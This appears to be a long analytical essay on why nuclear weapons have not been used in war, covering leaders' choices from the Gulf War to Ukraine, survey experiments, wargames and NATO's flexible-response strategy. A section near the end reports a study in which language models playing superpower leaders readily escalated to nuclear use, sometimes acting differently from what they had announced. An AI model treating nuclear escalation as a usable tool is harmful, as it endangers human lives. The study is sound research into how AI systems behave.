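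Before the Gulf War of 1991, the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked General Colin Powell to study nuclear options against Iraqi troops. Powell wrote in his memoirs that seriously damaging a single armoured division spread out in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. He showed Cheney the analysis and then had it destroyed. President Bush threatened Iraq with severe consequences if it used chemical weapons, but he had already decided not to respond with nuclear weapons, according to his secretary of state, James Baker.

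The United States left Afghanistan in 2021 after twenty years, and the Taliban took Kabul before the last troops had gone. No nuclear-armed state was likely to retaliate on the Taliban's behalf if the United States had used nuclear weapons. But those weapons could not have built an Afghan government able to survive, and by then American leaders wanted to leave more than to win.

### Russia in Ukraine, autumn 2022

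Russia came under greater pressure in Ukraine than the superpowers had in their guerrilla wars. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through near Kharkiv and were closing in on Kherson, the only regional capital Russia had captured since the invasion. President Putin called up 300,000 reservists and announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson. Podvig notes that Russia promised to protect these regions "with all available forces and means".

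American officials took this seriously. In October President Biden said that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said two years later that there had been a genuine risk that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons. The journalist Bob Woodward reported in his book *War* (2024) that American intelligence put the chance of nuclear use at 50 percent if Ukrainian forces surrounded the Russian troops in Kherson.

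Ukrainian forces did not surround the Russian troops in Kherson. In November 2022 Russia withdrew about 30,000 soldiers across the Dnipro river and gave up the city, which it had declared Russian six weeks before. The retreat shows that Putin preferred losing Kherson to using nuclear weapons there, but it leaves open what he would have done if his army had been trapped.

A nuclear weapon would have had limited military value against Ukrainian troops spread along a very long front, often close to Russian ones. Airfields, railway junctions and the government in Kyiv were more vulnerable, but Russia could attack those with conventional missiles, and in October 2022 it began a campaign against the power grid. Ukraine could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States could, and it warned Russia publicly and privately of "catastrophic" consequences without specifying them. Some retired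 American commanders suggested a large conventional attack on Russian forces in response.

The political risk of using nuclear weapons is easier to trace. Chinese and Indian leaders are believed to have pressed Putin not to use them, according to CSIS's *Why Russia Is Changing Its Nuclear Doctrine Now*, and both governments spoke publicly against nuclear use. Russia needed both countries to buy its oil. In November, G20 leaders declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". By then Russia had stated that its doctrine, which reserved nuclear weapons for extreme cases, did not permit "expansive interpretation".

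Whether Putin saw nuclear use as an option is unknown. Some of the alarm may have been the intended result of a bluff. Podvig points out that Russia could always have avoided defeat by stopping the war, which made it hard to present the loss of occupied land as a threat to Russia's existence.

### Ukraine from 2023 to late 2026

Despite Russia's nuclear threats, the United States and its allies later sent Ukraine tanks, fighter aircraft and longer-range missiles, several of which they had at first withheld. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region. Russia did not use nuclear weapons even though its own territory had been invaded, and it recovered the area with conventional forces and North Korean soldiers.

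The danger of nuclear use remained in late 2026. Pandey's *Russian President Vladimir Putin Could Use Tactical Nuclear Weapons In Ukraine* relays an August Bloomberg report, based on sources close to the Kremlin, that Putin could consider using tactical nuclear weapons as a last resort because he thought peace talks had reached a dead end. For the time being, Russia was considering heavier conventional missile attacks. President Zelensky and senior European officials confirmed that China had told Moscow not even to think about a nuclear explosion in Ukraine.

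On 1 October Putin said weapons of mass destruction must never be used, but warned that escalation could reach a "point of no return", according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk* (2026). *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, reports on an article published in November by Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's security council. Medvedev wrote that situations had already arisen in which Russian doctrine allowed nuclear use, but that Russia had not yet seen a "direct necessity" for it. The institute's analysts think Moscow makes such threats to get Western governments to stop Ukrainian drone and missile attacks on Russia. If Medvedev meant what he wrote, Russian leaders do not think they must use nuclear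 weapons whenever their doctrine allows it.

### Did restraint hold, or did threats pay?

Podvig argues that the war showed nuclear weapons are "essentially unusable", because even states that had not joined the West against Russia opposed its threats. Sergey Karaganov, a Russian strategist who has called for nuclear strikes on a NATO country, conceded in 2024 that Russia would first need to explain itself to the non-Western world.

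Others think Russia's nuclear threats achieved a good deal without any nuclear weapon being used. Desyatnikov (2026) argues in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* that the threats constrained American military aid under President Biden but had lost their force under President Trump by late October 2025. CISAC's *Russia, nuclear threats, and nuclear signaling* estimates a smaller effect, that the threats slowed decisions on weapons but did not stop deliveries. An interviewee in The Cipher Brief's *How Putin Uses Nuclear Coercion Against Ukraine and the West* warned that governments that reward nuclear coercion will see more of it, and mentioned South Korea's debate over getting its own bomb.

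Both readings can be right, because one concerns use and the other concerns threats. The threats could work only if Western leaders doubted that restraint would hold. How much the threats achieved is uncertain, since allies also delayed deliveries because of small stockpiles, training and domestic politics. *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) argues that imprecise talk about nuclear threats helps people who want to frighten others with them.

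### How well the explanations fit

Explanations for non-use make different predictions about what a nuclear-armed state will do when it is losing a war. Low stakes should count as one of these explanations, because a great power can usually survive losing a distant war.

| Explanation | Prediction | Best fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful target | Leaders consider nuclear weapons only where they would help | Both wars in Afghanistan | Dayan's demonstration, which needed no target |
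| Fear of retaliation | Restraint weakens when nobody is likely to retaliate | Ukraine | The United States against the Taliban |
| Reputation and precedent | Leaders worry about how others will react | Ukraine, after Chinese and Indian warnings | Soviet Afghanistan, where no such discussion is known |
| Taboo | Leaders refuse even a useful attack with few civilian deaths | Johnson over Khe Sanh | Nixon in 1969 and 1972 |
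| Low stakes | Leaders consider nuclear use only when survival is in danger | Dayan in 1973 | Nixon again |

No single explanation covers all the cases. The lack of suitable targets explains the most, but it doesn't explain why Johnson was angry about a plan to use nuclear weapons against an unusually suitable target. The taboo explains Johnson's restraint well. It is a poor explanation of Nixon's, unless it influenced the advisers who talked him out of using nuclear weapons, which it may have.

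### Limits of the evidence

Eight wars are too small a sample for the count alone to prove much. If each war had carried an independent 10 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of none in all eight would have been 43 percent (0.9⁸). At 30 percent per war, it would still have been about one in seventeen. The wars were neither equally dangerous nor independent, so these figures are only illustrative. What leaders said and did during each war is more informative.

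Much of the evidence about these decisions is still secret. Israel and Russia have released little, Powell had his study destroyed, and Sharp told his officers to keep the Fracture Jaw plan secret. Historians are also more likely to learn about plans to use nuclear weapons than about conversations in which someone briefly dismissed the idea.

The nuclear-armed states in these wars also seldom faced destruction, partly because their opponents limited how they fought. Avey (2019) argues in *Tempting fate* that states without nuclear weapons take on nuclear-armed opponents when they see ways to fight without giving them enough reason to use the bomb. Sadat's limited war fits this argument well. Non-use in such wars is therefore weak evidence about what a nuclear-armed government would do if an enemy army were approaching its capital.

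The historical record is also subject to survivorship bias. If one of these crises had led to a general nuclear war, there might be few historians left to study it, so anyone able to examine the record will find that no such war happened. The bias is weaker for limited attacks. If Nixon had used a nuclear weapon on a mountain pass in Laos and the war had spread no further, people would still be writing about it. The record is therefore reasonable evidence that leaders rarely come close to a limited nuclear attack, but much weaker evidence that the risk of a general nuclear war was low.

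## How strong is the aversion when people have to choose?

Real decisions about using nuclear weapons are few and poorly documented, so researchers have also asked people what they would do in invented crises. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions of a fictional news story or briefing, changing details such as the number of expected deaths. If answers differ between versions by more than chance would explain, the changed details caused the difference.

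The best-known experiments, which began in 2013, suggested that many Americans would accept a nuclear attack if it worked better than a conventional one or saved American soldiers. An experiment published in 2026, which offered people a wider choice of weapons, found a much stronger aversion.

### A choice of six weapons

For *Too brutal for war* (2026), Allison, Herzog and Sukin surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023. Participants imagined that Japan was in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States was considering an attack on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory. Each participant compared ten pairs of possible attacks. The target country, the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and the death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people) varied at random.

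The death toll affected participants' answers most, but the weapon mattered even when the death toll and the chance of success were the same. Participants preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions (which scatter many small bombs), chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. The gaps between the last three were small, and a much larger gap separated them from conventional weapons and cyberattacks. This division is close to the one the United Nations drew in 1948 when it defined weapons of mass destruction.

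Participants had to choose one attack from each pair, so they would have chosen an attack of average appeal about half the time. They chose nuclear attacks 32.7 percent of the time. When a nuclear attack was very likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one had only a moderate chance, 76 percent still chose the non-nuclear one. Both figures point to a strong aversion, but the 76 percent deserves some caution. It implies that only 24 percent chose the nuclear attack when it was more likely to succeed, and that advantage should have raised its share above the 32.7 percent average.

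Some of that aversion may have been fear of retaliation. China and Russia can respond with nuclear weapons, while al-Qaeda and Iran, the enemies in the best-known earlier experiments, could not. The death tolls were also vague, and people may imagine more deaths when they read "many" in connection with a nuclear attack. Allison and colleagues suggest another reason, that earlier studies gave people few alternatives to a nuclear attack, although a president would normally have several.

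### When a nuclear attack works better

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had found a much weaker aversion in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked Americans about attacking an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. Conventional and nuclear attacks would kill the same number of civilians, but the chance of destroying the laboratory varied. When both attacks were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear attack was twice as likely to succeed, about half did.

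People who opposed the nuclear attack mostly feared that it would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This fits Paul's tradition, which relies partly on worry about precedents, better than Tannenwald's taboo. If people found nuclear use unthinkable, they should not change their minds because it had become more effective.

Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino presented a similar scenario to participants in the United States, Britain, France and Israel in 2022. As Battistelli and Farruggia describe it in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (2025), terrorists in Libya were preparing a chemical attack that would kill an estimated 3,000 people in Washington, London, Paris or Tel Aviv, depending on the participant's country. A conventional strike had a 45 percent chance of destroying the terrorists' laboratory, and a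 nuclear strike 90 percent. Either would kill 2,700 people. The French were as willing as Americans to use nuclear weapons, and the Israelis were more willing.

The numbers in this scenario favour the nuclear strike over the conventional one, even for someone who values Libyan and Western lives equally. Suppose the chemical attack will certainly happen unless a strike destroys the laboratory:

- conventional strike: 2,700 + (0.55 × 3,000) = 4,350 expected deaths
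- nuclear strike: 2,700 + (0.10 × 3,000) = 3,000 expected deaths
- no strike: 3,000 expected deaths

A participant who felt obliged to strike could therefore have chosen the nuclear weapon to save lives. The answers are good evidence that many people do not hold an absolute taboo, but weaker evidence that people are indifferent to killing. Still, anyone who preferred the conventional strike to doing nothing must have valued lives in the capital more than lives in Libya.

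### American soldiers and Iranian civilians

Concern for civilians cannot explain the results of Sagan and Valentino's 2017 experiment, which recreated Truman's 1945 choice in an imaginary war with Iran. The United States could push on to Tehran and lose an estimated 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city to try to shock Iran into surrendering. About 56 percent of the Americans surveyed preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent did when it would kill 2 million. Allison and colleagues report that a majority would have backed the nuclear attack even in the second case, so some people who would not have chosen it were evidently prepared to support a president who did.

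This result is harsher than the one from 2013 because the attack broke both the norm against using nuclear weapons first and the norm against deliberately killing civilians. The soldiers' lives were also the only thing at stake. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) points out that the United States would eventually have won the war either way.

That article reports new experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, a substantial share of whom again supported the nuclear attack on Iran. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected number of American deaths rose. Support for an attack that would kill thousands of civilians also rose when the alternative was an attack that would kill millions. People with strongly punitive attitudes were especially likely to approve. The aversion therefore depends partly on the alternative to the nuclear attack. This helps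 explain why Allison and colleagues, who offered other ways of destroying the target, found much more aversion.

### Replies about wording, law and morality

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran Sagan and Valentino's experiment in 2020 with changes to the questions. They tested whether participants knew the relevant norms and international law, and whether the way the choice was presented affected their answers. Carpenter and Montgomery concluded, according to Goddard and Larkin, that ethical and legal norms against targeting civilians significantly constrain American opinion. This is a serious objection to the claim that norms hardly matter, but weaker support for the nuclear taboo, which is separate from the protection of civilians.

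In *Greater Goods* (2020), Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein argued that moral values can lead people to approve of a nuclear attack. Examples are loyalty to one's own group and the belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment. The 2026 finding about punitive attitudes supports their argument. If they are right, moral values lead some people to oppose a nuclear attack and others to support it, so a high level of approval does not show that people have put morality aside.

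Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland objected in 2023 that ordinary polls in the United States, Britain and France, unlike the experiments, show fairly strong opposition to using nuclear weapons. Battistelli and Farruggia found even stronger opposition in Italy. In their January 2025 survey of 802 adults, 81 percent said nuclear weapons were fundamentally different from conventional ones and that using them was always wrong, while 10 percent thought they were merely more powerful and sometimes appropriate to use.

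Battistelli and Farruggia think both kinds of survey can be right because ordinary polls record detached opinions, while vivid stories about terrorists or dying soldiers provoke emotional reactions. They also worry about how vivid the stories are. In the Libyan scenario, for example, participants read in the headline that military leaders believed a nuclear strike would double the chances of success. Sagan and Valentino reply that their participants were, if anything, too calm, since Americans in 1945 felt far more strongly about the war with Japan.

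The experiments are probably the better guide to public opinion in a crisis, because people would then be frightened and have a particular enemy in mind. But they would also hear arguments against a nuclear attack. In a 2025 study, Sagan and Valentino presented participants with competing arguments for and against nuclear use. Most arguments lost their effect once participants had heard the reply, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. But support still fell when participants were warned that an American attack would set a precedent and encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

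Vivid descriptions of a nuclear attack's consequences also made Americans less willing to support one, according to a study summarised by the anti-war group World BEYOND War in *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*. The study still called the taboo "fragile", because without such descriptions many people were willing to approve of an attack.

### Russian opinion

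Most of these surveys took place in democracies, although Russia has made the most prominent recent nuclear threats. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco surveyed Russians about using nuclear weapons in a war with NATO, published the results in 2023, and repeated the experiment after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that opinion had stayed stable, although Smetana and Onderco had expected that years of official threats might have made people more willing to approve of nuclear use.

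This is evidence against the idea that nuclear threats quickly wear down public aversion. It is weaker evidence about what Russians privately believe, because people in a wartime autocracy may be careful about what they tell pollsters. Putin also depends less on public approval than an elected leader does.

### Do leaders share the public's views?

The public does not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. For people who might advise on that decision, the closest equivalent to a survey experiment is a wargame, in which officials manage an imaginary crisis. Senior American officials played many of these games during the Cold War. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses the declassified records to examine whether the players chose nuclear attacks and how they explained their decisions.

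The players held back from using nuclear weapons because they wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation, worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Eisenhower's advisers gave much the same reasons in 1953. Pauly's evidence shows more restraint among officials than the surveys show among the public, but only the concern about reputation suggests a taboo, and the players may have been responding to a taboo that other people held. A game also lacks the grief and anger of a real war, which may make restraint easier.

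Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, compared officials and the public more directly by giving both parallel experiments. The American public was willing to support nuclear use, while military officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about the issue, answered more like the officers. Logan concludes that low knowledge and low interest help explain the public's willingness. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already dislike nuclear weapons may be more inclined to read about them.

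Public opinion could still matter if leaders pay attention to it. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment in which British members of parliament and British and American government employees read how much the public supported a nuclear attack. In one scenario, Iran had used chemical weapons, and a nuclear response would have been the first use of nuclear weapons. Participants who read that the public favoured this response were significantly more likely to endorse it and to believe that their country would carry it out.

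In another scenario, North Korea had already launched a nuclear attack. Public support affected British officials in this case but had no significant effect on American officials or members of parliament. So public opinion seems to matter most for first use. It could weaken or strengthen the officials' greater reluctance, depending on whether the public approves of a nuclear attack. The experiment cannot show how large the effect would be on a president, who would have intelligence reports and advisers as well as polls.

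### Is the taboo weakening?

In *Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever* (Foreign Policy, August 2025), Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts Amherst argues that the taboo remains strong. In surveys by the Human Security Lab, which she directs, 83 percent of Americans have consistently regarded nuclear use as a violation of international law since 2017. Soldiers and veterans were about as likely as other Americans to consider nuclear attacks on populated areas unlawful.

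Carpenter also reports that soldiers and veterans became more cautious during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The share who wanted nuclear weapons used only in "extreme and limited circumstances", rather than whenever the president chose, rose from 48 to 61 percent. Another 21 percent said the weapons should never be used.

UMass Amherst reports that in the lab's 2025 polling, 62 percent of respondents supported using nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans, and 44 percent wanted another authority besides the president to approve their use. Support for every limit in the poll had risen since July 2024. The earlier survey, Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024), had 1,500 participants, half of them soldiers or veterans, and a margin of error of about four percentage points.

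These figures support a more modest claim than Carpenter's title. A share that has stayed at 83 percent since 2017 shows only stability over that period. "Extreme and limited circumstances" could include the hypothetical wars in which majorities in other surveys supported nuclear use. The rise in support for limits also coincided with President Trump's return to office, so it may reflect distrust of him more than a change in views about nuclear weapons. The 62 percent figure is the best evidence for her claim, because a rule that allows nuclear use only in retaliation is close to the taboo.

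Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University takes the opposite view in *80 Years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. Jiang cites the near-collapse of arms control, new technologies that could make escalation more likely, Russian threats, and attacks on nuclear power plants. Jiang adds that surveys show the nuclear taboo is weaker than the taboo on chemical weapons. CISAC's *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo* also argues that the war has damaged the taboo.

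Most of Jiang's evidence concerns arsenals, treaties and the danger of war, all of which can get worse while people remain just as opposed to first use. A 2023 study by Smetana and colleagues found a stronger aversion to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, but Allison and colleagues found the reverse. Allison's group suggests that the earlier result came from people associating chemical weapons with "rogue" states, which its own scenario did not mention.

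Some people who want nuclear weapons for protection are also reluctant to use them. Germans and Dutch people may want American nuclear weapons nearby so that nobody uses one, though Battistelli and Farruggia regard the growing acceptance of these weapons in Germany and the Netherlands as a sign that the taboo is eroding. *Rethinking the deterrence* notes that Western publics support nuclear strikes in some studies and the abolition of nuclear weapons in others. In 2022, Americans generally preferred conventional military action to a nuclear response even if Russia used nuclear weapons in Ukraine (Peach, Fox and colleagues, 2025).

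Current evidence suggests that public aversion has been fairly stable and was never as firm as the word "taboo" implies. The agreements that once limited nuclear arsenals have clearly weakened. It is harder to tell whether leaders have become more willing to use nuclear weapons, because no comparable series of polls has surveyed leaders.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put similar choices to three large language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

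The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, that Payne adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. They saw a description of each action but not its rank. In 95 percent of the games at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, and in 76 percent at least one side reached the threshold for threatening a strategic nuclear attack.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
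|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, so GPT-5.2's 14 percent is two cases and Gemini's 7 percent is one. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it because the game occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. A few of Payne's footnotes describe both GPT-5.2 cases as deliberate, but the main text attributes them to accidents.

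Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not hold the models back. They mostly discussed nuclear weapons as useful tools and never expressed horror at them. All three models treated nuclear war as different in kind from conventional war, but not as forbidden. They were most reluctant to escalate to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, when running out of time could mean certain defeat. Even then, it tried to confine its attacks to military targets. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much more restrained than it was under pressure.

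The figures for tactical use may be too high, because Payne's ladder ranks threatening a strategic attack above actually using tactical weapons. A model that went straight to the threat would apparently count as having crossed the tactical threshold without using a nuclear weapon. In one game, Claude chose that threat partly because it remained "below actual nuclear use".

The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models had to play leaders with assigned personalities, one of them a risk-taker, and were warned in some scenarios that an opportunity might not come again. But the rules don't fully explain the models' behavior, since the models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when they were losing.

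Payne did not have people play the same game, so the results cannot show how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. An earlier study that Payne cites compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrains people, or may have learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He also says the human taboo might break under enough pressure. Twenty-one games are too few to settle any of this, and newer versions have since replaced all three models.

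Human planners have long written scenarios in which somebody uses nuclear weapons. *Politically unthinkable* examines why this happens so often in scenarios and never in practice, and recommends that scenarios include the political difficulties leaders face in real crises. Payne's turn-by-turn rules left out most of these difficulties, so a model could use nuclear weapons without losing an ally or a trading partner. Eisenhower and Putin both had reason to fear such losses.

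## How did NATO try to fight below the nuclear threshold?

A government that dreads nuclear war may still start one if its army cannot stop an attack without nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the members of NATO, the military alliance of North America and western Europe, believed their armies could not. Western estimates gave the Soviet Union 175 divisions, the large formations that make up an army's combat force. At Lisbon in 1952 NATO set a goal of more than 90 divisions, each to be larger and better armed than a Soviet one.

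NATO's members were not willing to pay for as many divisions as it had planned. As McNamara recalled in *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview about his years as defence secretary, Dulles proposed in 1954 that nuclear weapons replace the missing troops, and NATO cut its goal to 30 divisions. The remaining army would serve as a tripwire, so that almost any Soviet incursion would trigger an all-out nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

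This strategy, called massive retaliation, depended on American nuclear dominance. *The Great Strategy Debate* (Kugler, 1991) explains that the strategy lost its basis in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union acquired nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back. McNamara remembered a report by senior American officers, so secret that only one copy existed. The officers had found no way for NATO to start a nuclear war without destroying western Europe and the United States along with the Soviet Union.

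### The recount of Soviet divisions

McNamara wanted NATO to rely mainly on conventional forces, but few people thought it could match the 175 divisions the Soviet army supposedly had. Alain Enthoven's Systems Analysis Office in the Pentagon doubted that figure. His analysts studied American budgets and intelligence on Soviet forces side by side, which had not been usual before. The Soviet army had about two million men, while the American army had about one million men and 16 divisions. Counting everyone in each army, that meant roughly 11,000 soldiers for each Soviet division and 62,000 for each American one.

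US and Soviet divisions were not equivalent. The US Army said it needed 30,000 men in Europe for each division and its supporting troops, and 45,000 in wartime. A Soviet division and its support were less than half as large. Enthoven therefore told the intelligence agencies to count men, guns and tanks instead of divisions. On that basis, he recalled, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had about the same number of soldiers in central Europe.

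Early in 1963 McNamara complained to the head of the CIA that the official estimates of Soviet ground forces were making allies "despair" of ever having adequate conventional forces. According to a CIA history of its own work, a joint team from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency then had orders to discard all earlier positions and start again. The team had satellite photographs, as well as documents from Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West. The CIA's *Reappraisal of Soviet Ground Forces* (1963), which set out the team's terms of reference, allowed McNamara's staff to take part only as observers.

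| Estimate | Ready or partly ready divisions | Other divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | 175 active | 125 more within 30 days |
| 1962 | 80 combat-ready | 65 needing substantial reinforcement |
| 1965 | 108 able to fight at the start of a war | 31 skeleton divisions with about 20 percent of their men |

The categories changed between estimates, so the columns are only roughly comparable. But the total had already fallen to 145 before McMamara complained, and it fell only slightly further, to 139. The understanding of each division's strength changed more. According to the CIA (1965), Soviet divisions in eastern Europe had at least 90 percent of their wartime strength, while those in the Soviet interior had about 60 percent.

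The recount made conventional defence look feasible, but it did not show that NATO was already capable of it. Equal numbers of men do not guarantee equal strength, because an attacker can concentrate his forces where he chooses and the Warsaw Pact had more tanks. According to an October 1962 memorandum (National Security Archive, 1962), a General Polk thought the US Seventh Army in Germany could hold out for a very considerable period without nuclear weapons, but other American generals rated Soviet forces more highly.

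McNamara also found that good news could hurt the case for conventional improvements as much as bad news. In remarks to NATO ministers reproduced in Coleman's *Robert McNamara's Report to NATO in December 1963*, he said that journalists who used to call these improvements hopeless were now calling them unnecessary.

### McNamara at Athens

McNamara presented the new strategy, flexible response, to a closed meeting of NATO ministers at Athens in May 1962. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Goodpaster* quotes much of what he said about battlefield nuclear weapons. He argued that they had made sense when the Soviet stockpile was small and NATO might have stopped an invasion if it were the only side to use them. Now NATO had to expect a nuclear reply. Even a local exchange could be terrible for Europe, was unlikely to bring much military advantage, and might lead to general nuclear war.

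He did not entirely rule out nuclear first use. He thought that firing a very few weapons to show resolve might stop a Soviet advance, and he called this "a next-to-last option we cannot dismiss", though he did not think it was likely to work.

In December 1962 McNamara asked the allies to spend an extra $8.5 billion on conventional forces over five years. NATO had 24 divisions in central Europe, according to The Press' *Conventional Arms* (1962), and he regarded the planned 30 as a minimum. He thought NATO would need about 60 within a month of a massed attack.

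### The European objection

West European governments wanted to prevent any war, because a long conventional war would be nearly as disastrous for them as a nuclear one. The Second World War had ruined much of the continent even though no nuclear weapons were used there. Under massive retaliation, a Soviet leader who considered invading had to expect nuclear bombs on Moscow. If NATO built an army able to fight for weeks, he might conclude that the Americans did not intend to use nuclear weapons.

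His gamble would then look much safer. If the invasion failed, he would lose some divisions and retreat to the old border. The fighting would devastate Germany but spare Soviet and American territory. A stronger conventional defence could therefore make a war less likely to turn nuclear but more likely to start. Brodie made a similar complaint about the firebreak.

On this view, NATO's conventional weakness was useful because an alliance that would obviously lose without nuclear weapons could easily convince others that it might use them.

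Europeans also noticed that Washington was tightening its control over the weapons. In a November 1963 paper held by the Italian research institute IAI, Malcolm Hoag of RAND acknowledged that fast intercontinental missiles made it tempting for the United States to keep most of its weapons at home under one political authority. To Europeans this looked like "nuclear withdrawal", whatever the Americans said about credibility. Governments that believed the American nuclear threat already protected them were also reluctant to pay for more soldiers.

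### The American reply

American officials answered that a threat deters only if the enemy believes it. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, Soviet leaders might doubt that a president would sacrifice those cities over a small incursion. They could then seize territory in pieces too small to justify a nuclear war. McNamara told the ministers in December 1963 that relying on nuclear weapons alone would encourage "gamblers" among NATO's opponents.

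McNamara also denied that a major war could stay in Europe. In his "No Cities" speech at Ann Arbor, McNamara (1962) had already said that the United States was as concerned about Soviet nuclear weapons that could reach Europe as about those that could reach America. In 1963 he added that all American strategic forces, wherever based, would be available against any major aggression, even if the enemy had not used nuclear weapons. The United States had also increased the number of its tactical nuclear weapons in Europe by almost 60 percent since early 1961, rather than withdrawing them.

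The second half of McNamara's reply partly contradicted its strong first half. To reassure the allies, he repeated the threat to use nuclear weapons first, which he had told them was losing its credibility. Privately, he opposed ever carrying it out. The Europeans had therefore judged him correctly, although the president would have made the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The three responses in MC 14/3

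The allies argued over flexible response for five years. France, its firmest opponent, left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, and the other members adopted the strategy in December 1967 in document MC 14/3. Flexible response replaced massive retaliation, which NATO had approved in *Final Decision on MC 14/2(Revised)* (1957).

In MC 14/3, NATO (1968) set out three military responses to an attack:

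- **Direct defence** meant defeating the attack at the level of fighting the enemy had chosen, by physically stopping him from taking what he wanted. If it succeeded, the enemy would have to give up or take the responsibility for escalating.
- **Deliberate escalation** meant raising the scope or intensity of the fighting, under control where possible, until the cost and risk outweighed anything the enemy could gain. NATO might open another front, fire a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, or make selective nuclear strikes on military targets.
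- **General nuclear response** meant massive strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities and industry.

Against anything less than a major nuclear attack, NATO would begin with direct defence and move to deliberate escalation if that failed. Direct defence could include nuclear weapons if political leaders authorised them, and deliberate escalation could begin with purely conventional steps, so moving from one to the other did not necessarily mean moving from conventional to nuclear war.

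NATO also kept the nuclear threshold vague on purpose, so that an attacker could not predict its response with confidence. It expected to consult its members before using nuclear weapons against a limited attack, and it would use them "if necessary" against a full-scale conventional attack. How soon they became necessary would depend on the attack, how much warning NATO had, and how well its conventional forces could fight. NATO could therefore raise the threshold by adding troops and ammunition, without changing its written strategy.

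This was a compromise that let Americans stress the first response and Europeans the second. It also fitted awkwardly with Schelling's argument for clear limits, because NATO wanted Soviet leaders to recognise the difference between conventional and nuclear war but not to count on NATO using only conventional weapons.

### How far the forces changed

The United States enlarged its conventional forces. McNamara reported in 1963 that the number of combat-ready army divisions had risen by 45 percent in two years and the number of tactical air squadrons by a third since 1961. The army had also stored equipment for two divisions in Europe so that their soldiers could fly in and collect it. Some of this growth was a response to the Berlin crisis of 1961 rather than a result of the new strategy.

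The European allies did less. Enthoven recalled telling Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, that American planners wanted at least three months' ammunition in Europe. Healey saw no point in giving the British army in Germany more than three days' worth, because he thought the war would be over by then. Enthoven replied that supplying only three days' worth would make sure of that.

McNamara later complained that NATO had adopted flexible response "in a substantially diluted form" and never raised the forces he had asked for. *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense*, a Cold War article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that NATO still relied almost as heavily as ever on nuclear weapons because they were cheaper. In May 1985 NATO's Military Committee warned that, if trends continued, the alliance's conventional forces could not hold out long enough for governments to decide whether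 to escalate, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Conventional Arms Balance, Part 3* (1986).

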